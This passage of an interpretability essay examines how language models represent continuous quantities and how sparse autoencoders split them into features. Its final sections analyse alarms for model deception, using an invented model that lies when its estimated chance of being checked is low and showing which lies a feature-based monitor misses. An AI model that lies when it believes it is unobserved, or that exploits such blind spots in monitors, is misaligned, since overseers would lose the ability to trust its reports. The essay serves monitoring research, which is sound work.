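and added a multiple of s to activations for a mean of 300, aiming for 500. By the time the mean of the model's predictions reached 500, the predicted bell curve had become far wider than it should have been. The team then fitted a smooth curve through the averages for the means in between and moved the activations along that instead. The predictions again reached 500, and this time their spread stayed much closer to 100.

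Straight-line steering can, in principle, change a bell curve's mean without the side effect. The logarithm of a bell curve's height at x is −(x − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant. Averaging this expression for means of 300 and 700 gives −(x − 500)²/2σ² plus another constant, which is a bell curve around 500 with the original spread. A model whose activations mapped linearly and exactly to these logarithms could therefore keep all the means on one straight line. Llama's activations lie on a curve instead, so an overseer can't tell just from knowing what a variable is whether straight-line steering will disturb something else.

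The experiment is limited evidence about downstream computation because it intervenes after the last layer, where only a rescaling and one linear map remain before the token scores. The result therefore concerns how the model converts its estimate into token scores, and leaves open how earlier layers use that estimate. A wide bell curve is also not necessarily an unnatural state for the model. When the numbers in a list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model adjusted its mean quickly, but its predictions widened without any steering and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

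Sarfati and colleagues also tried to describe the activation for any mean μ and spread σ as a sum of separate contributions,

c(μ, σ) ≈ c₀ + u(μ) + v(σ)

where u comes from varying the mean at a fixed spread and v from varying the spread at a fixed mean. The reconstructed points missed the true ones clearly. A map of how activations change with the mean, made at one spread, is therefore unreliable at another. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to calibrate one coordinate at a time.

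*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* extends the comparison to more variables in Llama 3.1 8B. The team asked the model template questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages, such as how old Bob is if Alice is 7 and Bob is 5 years older. They averaged the layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve, called a spline, through the averages. They did the same with the model's outputs, treating each set of answer probabilities as a point in a second space.

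They then measured whether answers that lie far apart in the activations also lie far apart along the curve of outputs. For all four variables, distances along the activation curve matched the output distances better than straight-line distances did. The last two columns of the table give the total distance between the steered outputs and the curve of ordinary outputs, so lower numbers mean more natural behaviour.

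| Answers | Correlation with output distance, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation when steering along the curve | Deviation, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations of 0.999 are weaker evidence than they appear, because any two open curves that pass through the ages in the same order, at roughly even steps, will have almost perfectly correlated distances, whatever else differs between them. The steering results are stronger evidence. Steering along the curve moved probability from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, whereas steering along a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours and sometimes made an unrelated token more probable than any single day.

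The team also worked backwards from a path along the output curve, searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, months and letters, the activations they found followed the fitted curve fairly well (R² between 0.75 and 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match), and for ages less well (0.47). Straight lines scored between 0.23 and 0.42. However, the team searched only within part of the reduced space in which they had fitted the curve, so the paths had limited room to depart from it.

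Feucht and colleagues found that the same model does the addition at layer 18, so steering at layer 28 acts on an answer the model has already worked out. The steering results are good evidence that the last few layers turn positions on the loop smoothly into answer probabilities, but not that the model reasons by moving around the loop. The team say they have yet to manipulate intermediate quantities.

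Their model of a car in a valley gave the most extreme numbers, a correlation of 0.99 along the curve and 0.06 in a straight line. The curve folds back on itself, so that positions far apart in the valley can have neighbouring activations. But "behaviour" has an unusual meaning here. The team didn't measure distances between predicted images. They computed a probability for each position b from how near the activation v lies to the average activation μ_b for that position:

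p_b ∝ exp(−‖v − μ_b‖ / 0.5)

The correlation of 0.99 thus compares activations with a function of the same activations, so the predicted images are better evidence. When the team moved the activation along the curve, the car in the image drove smoothly up the hill. When they moved it along the straight line, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination.

### Texas, stripes and seasons

Other studies find that models pass through separate, nameable states. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same model that counts characters along a curve. They broke the activations for a given prompt into dictionary features and worked out which features excite or inhibit others. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku represents Texas as an intermediate step before answering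 Austin, and the researchers could both see and manipulate that step. Before Haiku writes a line of rhyming verse, it picks out words that could end the line, and these shape how it writes the rest.

Tracing can't establish that these steps are discrete, because it would produce a list of features whether they were discrete or continuous. When Gurnee and colleagues traced line-breaking with features, they found the character count split across ten features, with one active at about 35 to 55 characters, another at about 45 to 65, and so on. The curve described the same count more simply.

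Still, a state is a much better candidate for a discrete step than a character count. A state's capital doesn't vary smoothly with anything, so the model has to identify the exact state. Even the paper on the counting curves describes the more semantic steps, such as choosing the word "aluminum", only with features. A stricter test would be to shift the activation gradually from Texas towards another state and check whether the scores of the two capitals change mainly at one point along the way.

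In *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (2026), Miao, Zhou and colleagues trained an SAE on Dora-VAE, a model that compresses and reconstructs three-dimensional objects. Most of the SAE's features marked regions of space, often stripes along one axis, and each was either strongly active or almost off. These discrete states are surprising because three numbers would be enough to record where a point lies in space.

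The team then removed features gradually, in 848,000 trials on 53,000 objects, and recorded the error in the reconstructed object. The error typically stayed low at first, then rose steeply within a short interval and levelled off. The rise was sharper for features that mattered more. Parts of the object vanished and reappeared elsewhere instead of moving gradually. The team suggests that training favours such states because the signal that shapes a feature's direction is proportional to the feature's strength.

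The results on curves could also explain this finding. An SAE represents a continuous variable with features for separate regions, as it did for Haiku's character count. Subtracting a feature moves the activation in a straight line, which is why the car in the valley jumped. If Dora-VAE stores position along a bent surface, Miao and colleagues would have seen much the same thing. Deciding between the explanations would require moving activations along that surface, if there is one. Miao and colleagues also want the finding checked in other models and kinds of data.

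The more persuasive evidence that models sort quantities into categories comes from dates. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) gave language models the birthdays of three people and asked different questions about them. They compared candidate shapes for the activations, such as a line, a circle or a set of separate clusters. For each shape, they found the projection of the activations that fit it best and measured the remaining mismatch on new examples.

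The activations formed a ring on the words of the date. At the end of the prompt, the best-fitting shape depended on the question. It was a ring if the model had to put the dates in order, and clusters if it only had to say who was born in a certain season. This resembles model A, which computes a category because that is all the next step uses. It is also consistent with the small networks of Brandon and colleagues, some of which sorted angles into halves before doing the logic.

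The dates on the ring affect the answers. In Llama-3.2-3B, adding noise to just two dimensions of the date's first-layer activation lowered accuracy, while noise in randomly chosen subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The evidence for the clusters is weaker. The method picks whichever projection suits each shape, so a ring could persist in other directions, and rival shapes often had similar scores. A neat shape also doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. Of the eight models tested, an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 3 billion parameters formed the tightest clusters of seasons, but it named the right person only 26% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three names.

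### From these variables to the general hypothesis

No experiment has measured how much of a model's downstream computation uses continuous parameters, and generalising from these cases is risky for several reasons.

Smooth curves are easy to find with PCA. If points form a ring in which neighbours are similar, and the similarity between any two points depends only on how many steps apart they are, PCA finds directions that are sine and cosine waves around the ring. Plotting the first two normally gives a circle, whatever the points stand for. An ordered sequence with two ends usually gives an arch.

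Gurnee and colleagues produced a rippling curve much like Haiku's from artificial data. They took 150 vectors, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest, and used PCA to project them into five dimensions. They think the ripples are an efficient way to pack many values into few dimensions, and they may be right. But a curve in a plot shows only that neighbouring values have similar activations, which is true of almost any ordered variable, so the evidence that the model uses the curve has to come from the interventions.

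Averaging can also make the curves look cleaner and more continuous than the activations are. The spline for weekdays passes through seven averages, and the researchers interpolated the rest. Steering along it shows how later layers respond to intermediate points, but ordinary prompts may never produce activations there. Even where a curve represents a real quantity, individual activations scatter around it. For example, probes for Haiku's character count are typically off by about five characters. Most of the prompts also came from templates that varied little except in the variable of interest, and Tiblias and colleagues left out vague expressions such as "later" because they have no exact place on a curve.

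The choice of variables may well be the largest bias, since nearly all of these studies began with a quantity that the researchers knew to be ordered and could label exactly. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their geometric approach is straightforward for known continuous variables but hard to apply to more complex concepts. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* comes closest to an unbiased search. The team grouped the entries of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters and scored each for signs of a two-dimensional variable that doesn't split into simpler parts. The circles for weekdays, months and years all ranked in the top 30, but the team found few other clusters that they could interpret. They couldn't tell whether few such variables exist, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their method had missed some.

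Most of the models are also small by 2026 standards, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was a lightweight model. Tiblias and colleagues found mostly the same shapes in three Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. This is some evidence that the shapes persist in larger models, but they tested the effect of noise only on the smallest model.

The weak form of the hypothesis, that concepts have an inner geometry, is well supported. It holds for dates, numbers, positions and counts in models from several developers.

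The middle form has good support for some variables and little for others. The evidence is strongest for the character count and the room left on a line, where researchers have followed the quantity through several layers and shown that changing it changes the outcome. Sums in Llama come next, if one accepts whole numbers as values of a parameter. When the answer is a weekday, month, letter or age, the evidence covers only the last few layers, and for the mean of a bell curve it covers only the final read-out. Models seem to use categories when a task depends only on which state or season is involved, though the evidence for this is less direct. A plausible rule is that a model keeps a quantity until the computation no longer depends on the amount, then sorts it into categories.

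These experiments don't support the strong form, in which categories are only regions that observers draw, and the Texas step counts against it. None of the studies deals with deception or goals. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* lists refusal, sycophancy and persuasion among the concepts still to be tested, and leaves open whether a curve would be the right way to describe them.

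Line-breaking is probably the closest analogue to the invented rule for lying. In both, a model estimates several quantities, combines them into a margin and does one of two things depending on its sign. In Haiku the quantities stay continuous until the model computes the margin, so before then a monitor would have to look for amounts. It isn't known whether the final layers then use a flag like model A's or the margin itself. An experiment could test this by changing the room left on the line one character at a time, on both sides of the point where the word stops fitting.

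## How a sparse autoencoder divides up a continuous variable

The dictionary features that Gurnee and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku split the character count into ten overlapping ranges. The model represents the count along a curve that has no such divisions, so they come from the dictionary. A circle, the simplest curve, shows why.

### Covering a circle with straight directions

Take the rim of the clock face, with radius one and its centre at zero. Suppose a dictionary has N evenly spaced directions in that plane, and only one may fire for each activation. If a point lies at an angle φ from the nearest direction, the best strength for that direction is cos φ, which leaves sin² φ of the squared length unexplained. The worst points lie halfway between two directions, where φ = π/N, so the worst unexplained share is

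sin²(π/N)

This is about 15% for N = 8 and 1% for N = 32. Two signed coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, would describe every point exactly. SAE strengths can't be negative, so an SAE needs four entries to do the same, pointing along u, −u, v and −v, with at most two firing at once.

Four entries look like the better solution, but the usual sparsity penalty favours more. The penalty λ Σ f_i charges for total strength. A point midway between u and v has length one, yet rebuilding it takes a strength of 0.71 along each, or 1.41 in total. Closer directions waste less. If neighbouring directions are δ = 2π/N apart, and a point lies at φ from one of them and δ − φ from the other, the strengths that rebuild it exactly are sin(δ − φ)/sin δ and sin φ/sin δ. Averaged round the circle, their sum is

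tan(π/N) / (π/N)

| Directions | Worst unexplained share, one firing | Average unexplained share, one firing | Average total strength, exact with two firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 18% | 1.273 |
| 8 | 15% | 5% | 1.055 |
| 16 | 4% | 1.3% | 1.013 |
| 32 | 1% | 0.3% | 1.003 |

Going from four directions to eight therefore cuts the penalty by 17% without reducing accuracy, and going to 32 cuts it by another 5%. SAEs that keep only the k strongest features don't penalize feature strength, but they have only k features to describe everything in an activation, including the month. Describing the month with one feature instead of two frees a feature for something else, and with eight directions this loses only 5% of the month's squared length on average.

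In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle. When an SAE had more features available, each one fired on a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until dozens of features covered the circle.

A sparse autoencoder needs more directions to represent a surface than to represent a circle with the same accuracy. For large N, the worst error on the circle is about π²/N², so doubling the number of directions cuts the error to a quarter. On a surface with two intrinsic coordinates, doubling only halves the error, because the new directions have to fill an area. With eight coordinates, doubling reduces the error by about 16%.

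### Sums of points on manifolds

A real activation holds many variables at once. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe it as an additive mixture of manifolds:

a = Σ m_i(θ_i), summed over the few manifolds i that are present

m_i(θ_i) = b_i + γ_i(θ_i) V_i

Each manifold i has its own intrinsic coordinates θ_i. The function γ_i maps them to k_i numbers, V_i holds the k_i perpendicular directions that those numbers multiply, and b_i is an offset. The clock formula for the months is one such term, with γ(θ) = (r cos θ, r sin θ). For a sentence about a cold morning in March 1987, the sum would include a point from each of the month, year and temperature manifolds. If every manifold is a ray from zero, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use the model as a setting for proofs and don't claim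 that networks satisfy it.

The number of dimensions k_i determines how few features could suffice to represent a manifold, while the number of intrinsic coordinates determines how fast the number of features grows if they cover the manifold piece by piece. A circle has one coordinate and k = 2, the surface of a doughnut has two coordinates and k = 4, and Haiku's character count has one coordinate on a curve that needs about six dimensions.

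An SAE captures a manifold if a fixed group G of at most k features rebuilds every point on it to within some small error ε:

‖a − Σ_{i in G} f_i(a) d_i‖ ≤ ε for every a on the manifold

The same few features then represent every point on the manifold, and their strengths act as coordinates. The count of k assumes that strengths can be negative. If they can't, an SAE needs at least three directions, rather than two, to represent every point on a circle centred on zero.

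In shattering, separate features cover separate regions of the variable. If the months are arranged in a circle, a sparse autoencoder could shatter it into twelve features, one per month. Moving from March to April would then switch one feature off and the next one on.

In dilution, many features overlap and no small group represents the whole variable. For example, suppose eight features point in evenly spaced directions around the circle. Each fires with strength ½ cos φ, where φ is the angle between its direction and the point, and stays off when that value is negative. At most points four features fire, and together they reconstruct the point exactly. Each feature covers half the circle, so none identifies a single month, and four features in total would have been enough to reconstruct every point. Bhalla and colleagues call shattering and dilution together "tiling". They consider dilution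 worse for interpretability, partly because it's harder to regroup the features using statistics on which ones fire together.

### When a compact group is guaranteed

Bhalla and colleagues prove a recovery theorem for capture. Suppose that a manifold lies in a flat subspace of k dimensions, and that some k directions in the dictionary span exactly that subspace. Suppose also that the dictionary is incoherent, which means that the cosine similarity between any two of its directions, ignoring sign, is at most μ, with

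μ < 1/(2k − 1)

If the SAE also reconstructs every point on the manifold with error at most ε, then an idealised sparse decoder using the same dictionary captures the manifold with error at most a constant times ε. Informally, the conditions are low error, a sparsity setting that matches the manifold's dimension, and dictionary directions that aren't too similar to each other.

The condition on μ is strict. For a circle, k is 2, so μ has to be below 1/3, and any two directions must be more than about 70 degrees apart. A plane has room for only two such lines. Neighbouring directions among the eight in the table have a cosine of 0.71, so the theorem doesn't cover them or any other dictionary that tiles the circle. For a curve in six dimensions, the limit is 1/11. Trained dictionaries are often far from meeting the condition. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*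 (2025) describes high similarity among their directions and many redundant features. The theorem shows that a decoder will use the right compact group if the dictionary contains that group and little that resembles it, but it doesn't show whether training produces such a dictionary.

The idealised decoder is also better than a trained encoder. It uses orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the direction that best matches the part of the activation not yet accounted for, and refits the strengths after each pick. An SAE's encoder computes all the strengths in one pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls the resulting loss of quality the amortization gap, and notes that it can exist even when better sparse codes are available.

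The circle has such a gap, because a one-pass encoder can't produce the exact two-feature code when there are more than four directions. In that code, a feature's strength comes to a sharp point where the activation lines up with it, but the encoder gives max(0, A cos φ − B), which is rounded at the top. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves more generally that no single-layer encoder can recover every sparse code when the dictionary has more entries than the activation has numbers, as SAE dictionaries normally do. This is a worst-case result, but earlier work found that shallow encoders can recover most codes under suitable assumptions about the data, so the loss in a trained encoder has to be measured.

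### Forty-eight known manifolds, then Llama

Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data in which they knew every manifold. They made six versions of each of eight types of manifold, including circles, spheres, helices, Möbius strips and doughnuts, and placed these 48 manifolds in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four manifolds, with almost no noise. They trained SAEs with 512 entries on two million such points, allowing between 3 and 25 features to fire at a time.

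To score capture, they picked a few dictionary features for each manifold, one at a time, choosing whichever feature's direction explained the most remaining variation. They then measured how much of the manifold's true contribution they could reconstruct from those features' strengths alone. Capture was best when an intermediate number of features fired. With too few, unrelated manifolds shared features, and with too many, each manifold had redundant ones. The score peaked at about four features per point, but the features separated most cleanly into one group per manifold at 8 to 16. That range is closer to what exact capture would need, since the eight types of manifold take between one and four dimensions each, and four of them together need about ten on average.

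The SAEs captured the manifolds well only in part of the range, even though the test was fairly easy. All 48 manifolds together need only 126 dimensions, so they could almost have fitted into the 128-dimensional space at right angles. The 512 entries were more than enough to span them, even with separate entries for positive and negative directions. A language model probably represents far more than could fit at right angles in its space.

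The second test used layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The team trained five kinds of SAE on 500 million tokens: the standard version with a strength penalty, two that keep only the strongest features, one with a learned threshold for each feature, and one that nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 entries, and most runs let about 64, 128 or 256 features fire per token. The team kept only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. It then collected activations for quantities such as temperature, age, colour, day, year and sentence length, mostly from template prompts.

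None of the five architectures captured the manifolds compactly on average. Reconstruction kept improving as the team added features, and levelled off only when the number of features was well above the manifold's dimension. The requirement that feature strengths be positive could account for a factor of about two, but not for the much larger groups that Bhalla and colleagues describe as typical of dilution, which often have around ten times as many features as the manifold has dimensions.

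Some of the extra features in Llama may reflect other differences between the prompts. The team had to infer what each manifold contributed from those prompts, whereas in the artificial data they knew it exactly. They also tested only one layer of one model. But five training methods led to the same broad result, so a quirk of one architecture is unlikely to be the cause.

### What the pieces look like

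An SAE can split a single variable, such as the year, into features that don't resemble it. Bhalla and colleagues plotted how strongly each of the top features fired as the year in a prompt changed. Most SAEs had some features that fired on years ending in the same digit and others that carried information about the decade. For 1987, one feature might respond to the 7 and others to the 1980s. The features' responses usually rose and fell smoothly, much as those of the character-count features do in Haiku.

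The last-digit features may reflect a real part of the model. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B represents a number by several angles, one of which repeats every ten. Features that fire on every tenth year could each cover part of the circle for that angle. If so, the SAE has separated two components that are also separate in the model, and then divided each into regions.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows that a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the temperature curve and a feature for extreme heat fires at the other. Each label would be a reasonable description of where its feature fires, but a reader could not tell from either label that both features belong to one scale, or that the model can represent 60 degrees as lying between them.

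The labels can be misleading when nobody has thought of the variable in advance, as the curve of rhymes with "-ore" shows. Perfect rhymes such as "door" lie at one end of the curve, poor rhymes such as "wire" lie at the other, and "car" is in between. Goodfire lists 23 SAE features that reconstruct this curve. The automatic labels for 17 of them name words or fragments spelled with "or", such as "morph", "Norway" and "Corporate". The other six labels concern human evolution, parties in legal opinions, web-page tags, the sides of triangles, sentences in which scientists introduce an experiment, and names beginning with "Marg".

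Someone who saw all 23 together might guess that they had to do with "or". That guess would be about spelling, but the curve orders words by sound and includes "car" and "wire". Someone looking at one feature at a time would have no reason to group the label about triangles with the one about Norway. Each label may still be accurate for the passages it was based on.

### Competition for dictionary entries

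A dictionary has a fixed number of entries, so every entry that tiles a common manifold is unavailable for something else. Michaud and colleagues model this as an allocation problem. They rank the model's features by frequency, with the i-th feature present in a share p_i of activations, proportional to i^−(1+α). A larger α means that frequencies fall faster down the ranking. If L(n) is the loss that remains on a feature after it gets n entries, then the best dictionary with N entries minimises

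Σ p_i L(n_i), with Σ n_i = N

The first entry for a discrete feature removes most of its loss, and further entries don't help. The best dictionary therefore gives one entry to each of the N most common features, and a larger dictionary simply reaches rarer ones. For a manifold, the loss may instead fall gradually, as n^−β. If all features are like this, one more entry should bring the same benefit wherever it goes, which gives

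n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β))

The number of features that the SAE finds grows in proportion to N when β is greater than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) when β is less than α. In the second case, the share of entries that find a new feature shrinks towards zero as N grows. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features. Even one manifold can take up most of the dictionary. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold with a small β and all the others were discrete, a dictionary with 100 million entries found 3 million features, and nearly all the remaining 97 million entries went to the manifold.

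The earlier arithmetic suggests that a single circle would take few dictionary entries from rare states. Suppose a circular variable is present in one token in ten, a rare state occurs in one in a million, and λ is 0.1. Adding an entry to a circle that already has N reduces the loss by about 0.66/N³ on each token where the circle is present. An entry for the rare state reduces it by 0.9 each time the state occurs. Weighted by frequency, adding to the circle reduces the loss more until the circle has about 40 entries, a small share of a dictionary with tens of thousands. Manifolds with more coordinates use many more entries. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 entries, with β around 0.05.

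They leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of a model's features. They estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often the features of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs fire, which would put it above β. But in their model, the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, should equal −(1+α), which would make α negative and remove the problem. Their other estimate of α, which they call highly speculative, is 0.07 to 0.34, based on how quickly language models improve with size.

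They give more weight to the counterargument that real features vary in intensity, while the points on their spheres all had the same length. When they let the length vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling and used about two entries per dimension, one positive and one negative. The encoder's fixed threshold helps explain this. A feature with threshold 0.9 fires within 26 degrees of its direction for points of length one, within 63 degrees for points of length two, and never for points of length 0.5, so it can't mark out the same arc at every intensity.

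The later results from Llama weaken this argument, since real SAEs evidently don't find the compact solution for real manifolds. But the results don't show SAEs using huge numbers of features to tile a curve either. The rhyme curve took 23 features, and in a dictionary of 10 million, Gurnee and colleagues found ten that clearly tracked the character count. Heavy tiling should also produce many nearly parallel directions. Michaud and colleagues looked for these and found few in a Gemma Scope SAE. They found more in an image model, though these could be duplicates. The evidence so far suggests that SAEs waste a moderate number of entries on simple curves. They could waste many more on manifolds with many coordinates, which researchers have hardly examined.

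Even moderate competition matters if the dangerous states are rare. Deliberate deception by a model is probably uncommon in the text on which developers train SAEs. A state that occurs once in ten million tokens would appear about 50 times in the 500 million tokens that Bhalla and colleagues used. SAEs also learn rare features more slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) proves that, in standard training, the same error in a dictionary direction produces a smaller correction when the feature is rarer.

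*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives a harmless example from bird photographs. Very few of the birds had purple underparts, and the SAE didn't learn a feature for them. None of the four images retrieved by the best-matching feature showed the colour. Enlarging the dictionary may not fix this, because many of the added entries are narrower versions of existing features, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Training on text where the rare state is common would help, but a developer would first need to know how to produce that state.

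### Scattered or lost

Bhalla and colleagues also give the main reply on behalf of SAEs. If an SAE reconstructs activations well, its feature strengths must together preserve the geometry, however oddly they divide it. This follows from the decoder being a weighted sum. For a linear probe with weights w on the activation,

w · a = w · b + Σ f_i (w · d_i) + w · (a − â)

The probe can therefore run on the SAE's features instead, giving feature i the weight w · d_i. This omits only the last term, which is small if the reconstruction error is small. A month, a temperature or a character count that was readable in the activation remains readable in the features, although the SAE has spread it across them.

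Experiments support this. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt Haiku's activations from just the ten counting features, the averages for the 150 character counts stayed close to the original curve, with slight kinks near the features' own directions. Usually two or three features were active at once, and their relative strengths gave the position between them. Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs trained on Llama. Individual features matched poorly across the SAEs, but the coordinates that each SAE's features jointly gave to points on a particular manifold agreed closely. Two training runs could produce different features for the same manifold, just as turning all eight directions on the clock face by ten degrees would cover it equally well.

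To read information scattered across features, a researcher has to know which features belong together and how to combine them, which is much harder when the variable is unknown. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra work a complexity tax.

The reply also depends on accurate reconstruction, which is hardest where activations are most curved. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) examined 844 Gemma Scope SAEs across all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. In the larger model, widening the dictionary reduced the reconstruction error less in layers with higher curvature, and a measure of curvature explained 93% of the variation between layers in the size of that reduction.

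Curvature and the number of intrinsic coordinates rise together in those models, so the team used 150 artificial manifolds to separate their effects. SAEs reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly. On the curved ones, the number of coordinates mostly determined how quickly error fell as SAE width increased, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest width. Most layers of the real models had SAEs in only two widths, so these results don't show that the remaining error would persist in wider SAEs.

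The average error also gives almost no information about how well an SAE reconstructs a rare state. An SAE can explain 85% or even 99% of the variance across ordinary text and still reconstruct none of what distinguishes a state that occurs once in a million tokens. To find out whether the information is scattered or lost, someone would have to measure the error on examples of that state.

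## What an alarm built on SAE features would see and miss

An SAE may preserve a variable and still scatter it over many features, so it matters which features an alarm reads. The obvious design picks the features whose labels mention deception, hidden goals or suspicion of being tested, and raises an alarm when one of them fires strongly. For anyone to take comfort when nothing fires, four things have to hold:

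- Every state worth watching has a feature.
- The feature fires whenever the model is using that state.
- The feature's label is right.
- Silence therefore means that the state is absent.

Some researchers once hoped to show that a model was safe by listing all its features, which would have required these premises to hold without exception. If people act on an alarm only when it fires, they need just one feature with a roughly correct label.

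### How the premises fare under each hypothesis

A good SAE dictionary could include a feature for deception if the weak or middle form of the hypothesis is right. If the strong form is right, the model has no deception state for a feature to match. Even then, an SAE can learn a deception feature if the model's deceptive activations cluster together, because a direction through the cluster reduces reconstruction error and training will tend to add one. But this works best for states that are common and tightly clustered, and deceptive states may be rare and spread out.

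An SAE can also lack a feature because training didn't find it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. So a dictionary without a deception feature is very little evidence that the model lacks the concept.

Even if an SAE has a feature for deception, the feature may not fire on every instance. If deception is a concept with many variants, the feature might fire on invented figures but not on a misleading omission. If later layers use a quantity, the feature might fire on only part of its range. If deception is a region whose border moves with other parameters, a feature that matches the region in one setting will be wrong in another. Combining features can fix much of this, but only if someone knows which ones belong together.

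Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, mention another flaw, absorption, which is unrelated to curves. A general feature can stay off when a more specific one already accounts for the activation. A feature for false statements might therefore stay off when a model invents test results, because a narrower feature for invented results fires instead.

Labels can mislead under all three forms, as those for the rhyme curve did, but researchers can test them. In the standard check, which Smith and colleagues describe, a language model uses the label to estimate how strongly the feature fires on each of several new passages. The score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the true strengths.

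Averaging these scores over a dictionary can mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most features stand for particular pairs of words and are easy to explain, while a few unreadable ones account for nearly all the activity. They therefore weight each feature by how often it fires. That makes sense for understanding ordinary text, but it gives almost no weight to the rare-state features that an alarm would use. The check also includes few passages in which a rare state is present but its feature doesn't fire, so a good score is weak evidence that the feature rarely misses the state.

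### Ten features, three of them recognised

How much silence is worth depends on the share of cases that the alarm catches. Take again the invented model that lies when p, its estimate of the chance of a check, is below g / (g + l). Let an unchecked lie gain g = 2 and a lie that is caught cost l = 3, so that the model lies when p is below 40%. Its estimates run from 5% to 95%. An SAE has tiled p with ten features, centred on 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. The feature with centre c_j fires with strength

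f_j = max(0, 1 − |p − c_j| / 0.1)

Each feature fires when p is within ten percentage points of its centre. At most values of p, two features fire, and their strengths add up to one.

The labeller recognises three features, centred on 5%, 15% and 45%, which fire most strongly on passages about secret acts, unsupervised work, and people who can't tell whether anyone is watching. The features centred on 25% and 35% are labelled "ticket inspectors" and "tax audits". Both labels correctly describe the passages on which these features fire most strongly, and nobody thinks to use the features in an alarm for lying.

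Suppose that p varies evenly between 5% and 40% in runs where the model lies, and between 40% and 95% in honest runs.

| Alarm | Lies caught | Honest runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 15% feature above half strength | 29% | 0% |
| Strongest of the three above half strength | 43% | 18% |
| Any of the three firing at all | 71% | 27% |
| Probe over all ten features | 100% | 0% |

The false alarms come from the feature centred on 45%, which fires between 35% and 55%, mostly on the honest side of the border. Dropping that feature removes the false alarms, but the alarm then catches only 57% of the lies, even at the lowest possible threshold.

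Even with all three features and the lowest threshold, the alarm misses every lie the model tells when p is between 25% and 35%. If the model's estimate is 30% in a certain kind of task, the alarm will miss every lie in that task, however many runs it checks.

Silence from the alarm is still some evidence that the model isn't lying. With the lowest threshold, it multiplies the odds of a lie by 0.29/0.73, or about 0.4. If one run in 100 is a lie, about one in 250 of the silent runs is. But this calculation requires the catch rate, which the owner of a real dictionary would have to measure on known lies.

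The probe in the last row scores each run by

Σ (0.4 − c_j) f_j = 0.4 − p

This is positive exactly when the model lies. If none of the ten features fires, the score is zero, so runs in which the model makes no estimate don't trigger the alarm. The probe is perfect only while the stakes stay the same. With g = 1 and l = 4, it flags 27% of honest runs, and with g = 4 and l = 1, it catches only 47% of the lies. (Both figures again assume that p varies evenly on each side of the border.)

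All of these alarms can misfire when a text is about someone other than the model. A user who asks how often inspectors check tickets on the tram may activate the same features, even though the model's answer is honest. To avoid this, a developer would need to include such questions, labelled as harmless, in the probe's training examples.

### Probes on features against probes on activations

Training a probe on ten SAE features requires labeled examples, which a developer could instead use to train an ordinary linear probe directly on the activation. In 2025 Smith and colleagues compared the two approaches at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, using layer 20 of the open model Gemma 2 9B. They hoped that a probe restricted to a few meaningful features would work better on unfamiliar prompts because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

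The training set contained 4,046 prompts, with the harmful ones from one public collection and the harmless ones from another. Some of the harmful prompts were wrapped in jailbreaks, texts meant to get around a model's refusals. Some harmful-looking prompts were rewritten to be innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the text contains. The generalisation test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new innocuous rewrites.

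The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. SAE probes using roughly five to twenty features came close to the linear probe on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

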